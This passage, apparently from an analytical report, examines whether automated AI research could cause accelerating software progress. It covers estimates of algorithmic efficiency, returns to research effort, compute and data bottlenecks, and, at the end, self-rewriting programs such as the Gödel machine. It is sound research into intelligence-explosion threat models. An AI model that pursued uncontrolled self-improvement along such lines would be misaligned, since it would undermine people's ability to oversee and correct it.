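The ablation study seems to be evidence against Millidge's view, since Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web collections are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. However, they were trying to explain a fall in loss, which is a poor measure of the value of data. A model trained on carefully chosen textbooks and working code may be no better at predicting random web pages, yet much better at answering questions and programming. Millidge could therefore be right about practical ability even if network design explains most of the improvement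 in loss.

Better data can raise capability on the same chips, so whether it counts as algorithmic progress matters little for a feedback loop in software. But gains from better data and gains from better algorithms could run out at different times. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web pages is probably a one-time gain, while AI systems could help produce more data for post-training.

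### Whether the rate has fallen

None of these estimates for language models shows that progress has slowed, but most of them couldn't have shown a slowdown. The 2024 fit to 231 models assumes a constant rate of progress, and the 700-fold figure for GPT-2 compares only the first year with the last. Comparing studies from different years doesn't help much, because the newer ones count more kinds of progress and have very wide margins of error.

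Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within one data set. On their scale, the best models' rate of improvement almost doubled, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 units a year afterwards. This is evidence against a slowdown in AI as a whole, but these rates include the effect of growing compute. The method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

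The ablations are the best evidence for a slowdown. If the transformer of 2017 and the Chinchilla correction of 2022 produced 88% of the gain up to 2023, progress came mostly from two discoveries rather than a steady supply. Researchers published many refinements to the transformer after 2017, but the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested, by removing them all at once, improved efficiency only 1.33-fold. Measured efficiency could still rise because the transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute each year.

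The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. In one example, a series of ever larger transformers all use the same mixture-of-experts method. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Nobody discovers anything new in this example, yet the usual method of comparing against an old model shows exponential progress. Some of the progress measured up to 2023 probably came from larger models in this way rather than from new discoveries. How much of the measured progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips is a separate question.

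The ablations leave out most of the data work and all of the reinforcement learning that followed, so they can't show that progress has slowed since 2023. The higher estimates for recent models make such a slowdown unlikely, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

Research effort grew quickly over the same years. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total staff of leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In Jones's equation, the rate of progress can hold steady while research effort grows only if β is above 0. So if the rate has been roughly steady, ideas have been getting harder to find, and companies have kept up the pace by putting far more staff and chips into research.

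## How much research each improvement costs

We can't tell from the rate of progress alone whether a feedback loop would speed up, because research effort has been growing so quickly. We need an estimate of r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It comes from Jones's equation, in which efficiency (A) grows at a rate of δL^λ/A^β, where L is research effort. If this rate stays steady while effort rises, A^β must be growing as fast as L^λ. So β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort, and r, which is λ/β, is the ratio of the two growth rates.

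If efficiency and effort both triple every year, each doubles 1.58 times a year, so r is 1.58/1.58 = 1, exactly at the threshold for acceleration. If effort still triples but efficiency rises tenfold a year, efficiency doubles 3.32 times and r is about 2.1. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold, r is about 0.37. Published estimates for language models include all three rates of efficiency growth, so people who disagree about how fast algorithms improve will often disagree about whether r is above 1.

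Errors in measuring effort matter just as much. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1 when effort also triples but about 1.6 when effort only doubles.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. It can be very inaccurate when progress hasn't settled into a steady pattern. For example, a team that never grows still makes some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in effort gives an infinite r, whatever the true value is.

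### What research costs in other industries

The best-known study of rising research costs is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If crop yields keep rising by 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves. For the whole US economy, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of university-educated men.

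"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found falling research productivity in almost every area it examined. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Crop yields kept rising, but only with much more research, and research productivity also fell by most of the paper's measures of medical progress.

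For computer chips, r is very high despite the 18-fold increase in researchers. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only 4.2 times, so r is about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of r for the cost of computing power, about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that both may be somewhat too high. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find even in a field where r is far above 1.

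The estimate for the whole US economy is much lower. Economists measure its technology by total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, this productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.32. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 means that each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the one before. If AI software were this hard to improve, a feedback loop on fixed hardware would slow down very quickly.

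However, the figure for the whole economy is not very reliable. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that it is hard to tell what caused what. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. When they fitted a more careful model, they got an r of about 0.25, but couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The low r is reliable only if we already believe that more research speeds up growth, which most people do, though the data barely support it.

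r may be higher for software than for the economy as a whole. The economy includes many activities, such as haircuts, that research hardly improves, so the economy-wide average is a poor guide to one fast-moving technology. Different kinds of software improvement also multiply together, so a better training method, better post-training and a faster way to run the finished model can each make the others more valuable.

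Another common but weaker reason is that programmers can test an idea in minutes, while plant breeders wait for a harvest and drug companies wait years for a trial. But quick testing mostly makes research faster at every stage, which means a larger δ in Jones's equation. It doesn't show that later ideas will be easier to find.

### Stockfish, the field with the best data

Stockfish, the open-source chess engine, has unusually good records. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and they also publish how many points extra computing time adds. *Estimating Idea Production* uses the gains from computing time to convert each version's Elo gain into a gain in efficiency. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 points, so a version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient.

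For research effort, the study uses the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. With 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests, it could estimate λ and β separately:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

This r is just below 1, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Epoch AI, where all three authors worked, called this estimate weak evidence against a runaway loop, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

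A loop with these values would slow down very gradually. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of tests, the next doubling would take about 6% longer, and the tenth would take about 1.7 times as long as the first.

The naive method divides Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. According to the fitted model, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that because it hadn't yet slowed to its long-run pace. AI research may be in the same position, since effort there has also grown quickly for only a few years.

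The chess estimate also has problems. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could make testing appear to contribute more to progress than it does. In 2020 the engine's efficiency jumped when it adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, and under the fitted model this jump is a rare chance event. Tests also use a lot of computing power and no thought, so an r based on them measures the return to running more experiments. Automated researchers might contribute something quite different.

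### Four fields with one measurement each

In other kinds of software, researchers usually know only the average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields and measured effort by the number of different authors who had published papers on each. The table adds chess for comparison.

| Field | Period | Efficiency gain | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
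| Chess engines | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 |

SAT solvers are the programs for logic puzzles that Fichte and colleagues tested. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range of r is 0.8 to 2.4, so r is not significantly different from 1. The same is true of the other three fields below chess in the table.

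SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a far higher r, presumably because the number of people working on them also grew slowly. An AI loop for SAT solvers might therefore start slowly and speed up a lot.

With only one measurement per field, the result depends heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a range of plausible values (the prior) and adjusts it to fit the data. The prior they describe gives λ and β the same distribution, so before they looked at any data, r was as likely to be above 1 as below it. The central estimate for linear programming is 1.1, which is so close to the prior's midpoint of 1 that it is weak evidence that r is above 1, although the data do narrow the range of plausible values.

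Some of the efficiency figures are also very rough. The two-year doubling for SAT solvers was inferred from Moore's law and a statement that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a program needs, and the one for computer vision measures training compute. Neither measures the compute needed to run a finished system, which is the quantity that matters for the size of an AI workforce.

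Even so, other models use these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical r for software but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β.

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson think computer vision is more relevant because it is closer to today's leading AI systems. Both choices are reasonable, but the chess estimate puts r slightly below the threshold and the computer vision estimate puts it above.

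### Adjusting the numbers for self-improving AI

Eth and Davidson start from these estimates and add a rougher one for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They rightly advise treating this estimate with great caution, because most programmers don't work on inventing better algorithms.

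Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. Studies of training efficiency leave out post-training and methods that let a model think faster, and including these might double r. The studies also leave out most of the benefit of making AI more capable, and including that might double r again. Their best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4.

Holding hardware fixed brings the estimate back down, to a range of about 0.5 to 2. In the past, researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. Larger computers also let them look for easy gains in algorithms that are useful only at scales nobody had been able to try before. With a fixed stock of chips, both advantages disappear.

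Davidson has also worked through a more detailed version of this calculation:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get steeper over time | 1.2 |

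The upward and downward steps nearly cancel out, and most of them are educated guesses. For the first step, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson chose 2. If he had kept the other steps in proportion, the final r would have been about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5. This one choice can therefore determine whether the loop clearly accelerates.

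Davidson has a more specific reason for lowering r from 3 to 1.7. Hernandez and Brown's figures for image classifiers imply that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in Erdil and Besiroglu's study. Davidson attributes the difference to growing hardware and therefore multiplies r by 9/16. The two studies also used different methods, so hardware may not explain the whole gap.

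The last step allows for returns that diminish more steeply as software improves. Most fields have a lower r than software, and Davidson thinks software may come to resemble them. He also assumes that r will fall steadily to zero at the physical limit, which he estimates is about ten tenfold improvements away. An r of 1.7 then falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, and he allows for a total fall of about 0.5 by 2030. If r keeps falling at this pace, it will drop from 1.2 to 1 after about a 15-fold improvement, and the acceleration will end. However, nobody has measured how r changes as software approaches its limits.

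Davidson's overall range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which he and Tom Houlden also used in a model they published in August 2025. He spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

### Why Ho and Whitfill distrust the estimates

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, one of the three researchers behind the 2024 estimates, argued that the data and models behind this debate are weaker than most people realise. Their new central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty was so large that they still considered both acceleration and fizzling out plausible.

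Their first objection is that nobody knows exactly what to count as research effort. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips at AI companies misses academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise the estimate of r.

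Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty when they wanted to study the falling price of light, according to Erdil and colleagues. The research behind it included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and Bloom's team left the case out because they couldn't construct a measure that covered all of it. AI progress draws on at least as many fields, and a researcher who leaves them out can easily get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

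Progress is also hard to measure. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that algorithms improved at a constant pace. That assumption is wrong if reasoning models sped up progress.

Another problem is that AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, which makes it hard to know how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with estimates for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while they took training efficiency to have improved about 3-fold a year across the field. The same data then support quite different values of r:

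| What drives progress | Implied r |
|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.3 |
| Two-thirds compute, one-third staff | 0.96 |
| Compute only | 0.85 |

Ho and Whitfill chose the mixture in the middle row. They reasoned that if companies spend sensibly, each input's share of the research budget should roughly match its contribution. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff and including their company stock raises compute's share to about 75%, so they used 67%, midway between the two. If efficiency actually improved tenfold a year, as Ho has since suggested for all stages of development, r in the middle row would be about 2.0.

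For self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips, even the mixed estimate is too high. Better software would supply more AI labour, but labour accounts for only a third of the research effort in this calculation. The simplest model of how labour and experiments combine multiplies r by a third, which reduces the mixed estimate from 0.96 to about 0.32. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson only halve their range to correct for this problem. The right correction depends on how well extra AI labour can make up for missing experiments, which can't be worked out from historical growth rates alone.

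Ho and Whitfill also object to applying Jones's equation so far outside the conditions it was designed for, an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automated research could multiply the effort by a thousand within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an enormous team could make years of progress in five minutes, even though researchers must wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This problem mostly concerns how fast progress could be at first, but it is also a reason to doubt that past values of r will still hold.

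Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments over further analysis of the same historical data. A company could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. It could also check whether methods discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. These experiments would help separate the effect of computing power from that of labour. Ho and Whitfill admit that the most informative versions need as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

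### More researchers or better ones

Eth and Davidson respond to low estimates mainly by arguing that better software also makes each AI more intelligent, and that one more intelligent researcher may be worth more than many average ones. They point out that AI has become economically important far more because it can do new things than because old abilities have become cheaper. If companies use a training method that is twice as efficient to build a more capable model, that model could add more research than doubling the number of copies of the old one would.

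This is a strong argument that studies of efficiency alone miss something important, but it's much harder to say how much it should raise estimates of r. Economists have data on what happens when a field gets more researchers, but almost none on what happens when all its researchers become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill add that the argument could also lower estimates of r. If progress is measured by how intelligent AI systems are, it has plausibly been slower than the growth of effective compute, so each doubling of research effort may have produced less progress than the efficiency figures suggest.

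Studies of human productivity don't settle this, because they compare people within a narrow range of ability, most of whom work on tasks unlike AI research. A small advantage in ability may help a lot when one person chooses everyone else's experiments, but hardly at all when the whole team is waiting for chips.

### Which values the evidence leaves open

Software has probably been much easier to improve than the economy as a whole. Stockfish's r is more than three standard errors above the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, and the low end of the range for computer vision is about 0.8. But the software estimates come from periods when both labour and computing power could grow. If self-improving AI can increase only the labour, a value as low as 0.3 becomes plausible again.

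The estimates don't show whether r is slightly below or slightly above 1, and the values they leave possible have very different consequences. If λ is 1, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling of efficiency take 2.8 times as long as the last, while an r of 3.6 cuts the time by about 40%. The estimates are also all based on human researchers working on software that was below or only moderately above human level in its field, so they provide no direct evidence about whether returns would diminish faster once AI systems were far better researchers than people.

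More published studies of old algorithms probably won't narrow the range much. AI companies have far better records of how many people worked on each improvement, how many experiments they ran and how much training compute the improvement saved. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. If companies did the same for research effort, those outsiders could estimate r for language models directly and see whether it changes as AI takes over more of the work.

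## Whether scarce computing power and data hold the loop back

Automated researchers may come up with new training methods using very little computing power, but finding out which ones work usually means training models with and without each change, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, better software can keep increasing the number of automated researchers but not the hardware available for their experiments.

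Experiments already seem to take up most of the computing power that AI companies use to develop models. Cunningham and colleagues quote an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of released models. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so they compete with experiments for computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though this doesn't show how large the share has become.

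These figures show that companies find experiments worth paying for, but they don't show how well companies could do with fewer. A company with plenty of chips and few good researchers may sensibly run many experiments that more careful thought would have made unnecessary.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists often describe how well one input replaces another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research, it is:

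R = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is total research effort, E is experiment compute, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight α measures how much experiment compute matters compared with labour at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

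Suppose E and L both start at 1, so R is also 1, and then the number of researchers grows without limit while experiment compute stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5) and a ρ of −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so research can never exceed 32 times its starting speed, however many researchers are added. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α), and R has no such cap. The same is true for higher values of ρ.

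With equal weights, extra researchers multiply research effort as follows:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Whether ρ is −0.4 or 0 makes little difference with ten times as many researchers, but an enormous difference with 100,000 times as many. The limit also depends on the weight given to experiments. If that weight is two-thirds, roughly compute's share of OpenAI's research spending in the earlier estimate, the limit for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

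A cap on research effort eventually makes the loop fizzle out, but efficiency could rise a lot first. Near the cap, more researchers add almost nothing, so progress slows as it would with a fixed human staff. Suppose efficiency doubles in six months with human researchers, λ is 1 and β is 0.8. If unlimited AI researchers then make research 32 times as fast, the first doubling takes less than six days, and efficiency rises 128-fold in about a year. The next doubling takes nine months, longer than the six months human researchers needed at the start.

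### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants to keep costs down should respond by using far more computing power per researcher if the two are good substitutes, and should keep the ratio nearly the same if they aren't.

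For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies that

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Suppose that price halves relative to wages. With a σ of 1, compute per researcher doubles and the company still spends the same share of its research budget on each. With a σ of 0, compute per researcher doesn't change.

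Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute between 2014 and 2024. They estimated a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies would use six times as much compute per researcher if its relative price halved. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for the poor quality of some of the data. If the estimate is right, there is no cap on what adding researchers can achieve.

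They then tried a different measure of the scarce input. A result from a tiny model might not hold for a large one, so the scarce input may be the number of experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the company's largest models, rather than computing power as such. They measured this by dividing experiment compute by training compute, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The CES formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

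The two estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but a company's largest model uses ten times as much of it, an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest model costs five times as much as before. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If raw compute is the input that matters, they were spending a larger share on something that had become cheaper, as we'd expect if it easily replaces labour. If large experiments are the input that matters, they were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace it.

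Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed drastically. They also had no direct data on experiment compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they accept that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

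Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, rather than a third as much. The news report may have counted some experiments as training. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the estimates of σ would not be affected, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort them.

The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but σ is now below 1, so the cap returns. With equal weights, research could go only about 325 times as fast. The standard error is 0.10, so a σ slightly above 1 is also plausible.

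Whether σ is above or below 1 matters because it changes the condition for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware is fixed. In the notation of Jones's equation, the conditions are:

| Substitution between researchers and compute | Condition for acceleration | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
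| σ equal to 1 | (1−α)λ > β | r above 1/(1−α) |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | no positive r is high enough |

When σ is above 1, abundant AI labour can make up for the fixed supply of experiments, so the condition is the same as in the simplest model of full automation. When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight, so r has to be above 3 if labour's weight is a third. When σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it implausible that discoveries get easier in this way, because even a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion.

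Even if these conditions for endless acceleration aren't met, there could still be a large burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that companies could cheaply get better evidence by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether small experiments are enough

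Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Epoch AI researchers had argued from evidence in other industries that computing power could stop the loop. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, or a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He says that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15 and that, with equal weights, a ρ of −0.15 would cap AI research at about 100 times its present pace.

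Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data behind them, but automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. The studies also tend to measure short-run effects, when a factory that hires more workers still has the same machines and working methods. Over longer periods, firms find methods that suit the labour and machinery they have, and estimates of ρ rise towards 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

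Studies of manufacturing also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if its research staff were all as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but they suggest that better judgement can get a lot more out of the same chips.

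His more practical argument is that researchers have many ways to use less computing power on experiments. They could use smaller models, choose better ideas to test, design more informative tests, and stop runs once they are clearly failing. They could also make the code faster or look for improvements that need little training. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Davidson therefore finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers couldn't make AI progress even ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't make it 30 times as fast. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

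This conclusion relies heavily on intuition, because the plausible speeds come from Davidson's thinking and conversations with AI researchers. He also says that values of ρ in this range give similar results until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the results seem to diverge sooner. With equal weights and 1,000 times the labour, research is about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, but only ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

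Davidson's reply also gives an argument that doesn't depend on ρ. The scarce input is experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Research effort then doubles too, whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

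Sceptics can answer that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. When algorithms improve, companies use the efficiency gains to make their best models more capable, so the largest runs take as much compute as before, and so does an experiment a hundredth of their size. A fixed stock of chips can therefore run no more of these experiments than before, and if researchers can't do without them, compute again limits progress.

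Davidson replies that researchers may learn to predict what will work in large models from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total AI compute. If these experiments were a severe bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

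The historical argument is weaker than it first appears. A leading company might have kept up its number of large experiments by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. The research workforce also grew rapidly, which may have made up for fewer experiments per researcher. Some of the measured progress may also have come from using existing methods in larger models, so the rate of new discoveries could have fallen without anyone noticing. But the history is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that researchers can achieve nothing without a proportional increase in large experiments.

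Much therefore depends on whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls a crux of the debate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve the extrapolation. AI might speed up this research. It would still need some large experiments to check the predictions, but far fewer than if it had to test every idea at full size.

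### Algorithms that need larger computers

Even if researchers could find better algorithms without large experiments, they might not have enough computing power to use them. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by assuming that capability (C) depends only on effective compute, so that C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Under this assumption, better algorithms are equally useful at any scale.

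Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The loop could keep producing better algorithms, but no model would become more capable until the company got more chips.

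As in the earlier example of ever larger transformers, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress in this model. Suppose A is already 1,000 and a company increases T from 100 to 1,000. Capability rises 100-fold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Someone who assumes that C = A × T would attribute a tenfold gain to the extra compute and another tenfold to better algorithms, although nobody discovered anything. If T then stopped growing, this apparent algorithmic progress would stop too.

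The evidence supports a milder version of this problem. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage over older models grew with scale, while most other improvements helped by about the same amount at every size they tested. Some gains would therefore probably continue on fixed hardware. Epoch AI argues that earlier analyses of self-improvement ignored the problem of scale-dependent methods, but adds that some of them also used estimates of software progress that were too low, an error with the opposite effect.

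Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the pessimistic reading. Companies kept buying more chips, and that may be why researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale. In principle, we could already know how to build a superintelligent AI and lack only the computers to run it. We don't, plausibly because researchers have little reason to look for methods that need computers nobody owns, and they couldn't test them. By the same reasoning, a company whose hardware stopped growing would start looking for methods that get more out of the hardware it has.

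This seems reasonable, since a company that expects much more training compute next year has little reason to perfect a method that works only at this year's scale. But it is hard to say how much redirected research would achieve. Academic laboratories already have to make good use of small budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues measured only modest gains at small scale. However, their experiments mostly tested methods that became standard in large models, so they could have missed methods that mainly help small ones. A leading company would also have a very large stock of chips, even if that stock stopped growing, so it could still use many methods that don't help a university.

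### Data that AI can make and data it has to collect

More capable models also need suitable training data. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, new internet data won't appear fast enough to sustain today's pace of AI progress beyond 2028 if present trends continue. Human experts may not be able to fill the gap once models surpass them.

One way around the shortage is to learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues note that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributed most algorithmic progress to methods that do this, which implies that data won't become a bottleneck. But if Millidge is right that most recent progress came from better data, the loop would need a continuing supply of better data as well as better methods.

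AI can produce some of that data itself in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check its answers. But if a model solves a hard problem only once in a hundred tries, it has to generate about a hundred solutions to get each correct one. These attempts use chips that could otherwise run experiments or AI researchers, so generating data can turn a shortage of data into a shortage of compute.

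AI research can supply much of its own data in the same way. An AI system can change a training program, run it, and see whether the new model learns faster. Later systems can learn which ideas are worth trying from the records of every experiment, including the failed ones. Running these experiments is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, but it requires nothing from outside the company's computers.

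Biology is different because someone has to run a trial to find out how a new drug affects patients. A model can't discover that by generating more text about drugs. Companies can collect some other kinds of missing data as more people use their products, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which AI-driven economic growth supplies more data. But that loop depends on events in the outside world and can't move as quickly as one that involves only software.

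Scarce data might therefore limit what AI is good at without stopping the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency always makes AI 0.8% better at AI research. It might also make AI 0.8% better at biology at first, but only 0.1% better once AI has learned most of what it can from published results. The loop would be as strong as before, but progress in biology would increasingly depend on new laboratory data.

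## Programs that rewrite their own code

Editing its own code is the most literal way for a program to improve itself. Computer scientists had a theory of such programs long before anyone could build a useful one. In most experiments since 2023, a language model has rewritten the software around it while the model itself stayed the same.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it the Gödel machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed that mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

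The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the machine's own code, its surroundings and its "utility", a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. It then works like this:

1. While the task program runs, the proof searcher goes through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite now would give a higher expected utility than continuing to search.
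3. If it finds one, the machine switches to the new program for good.
4. The new program carries on from there.

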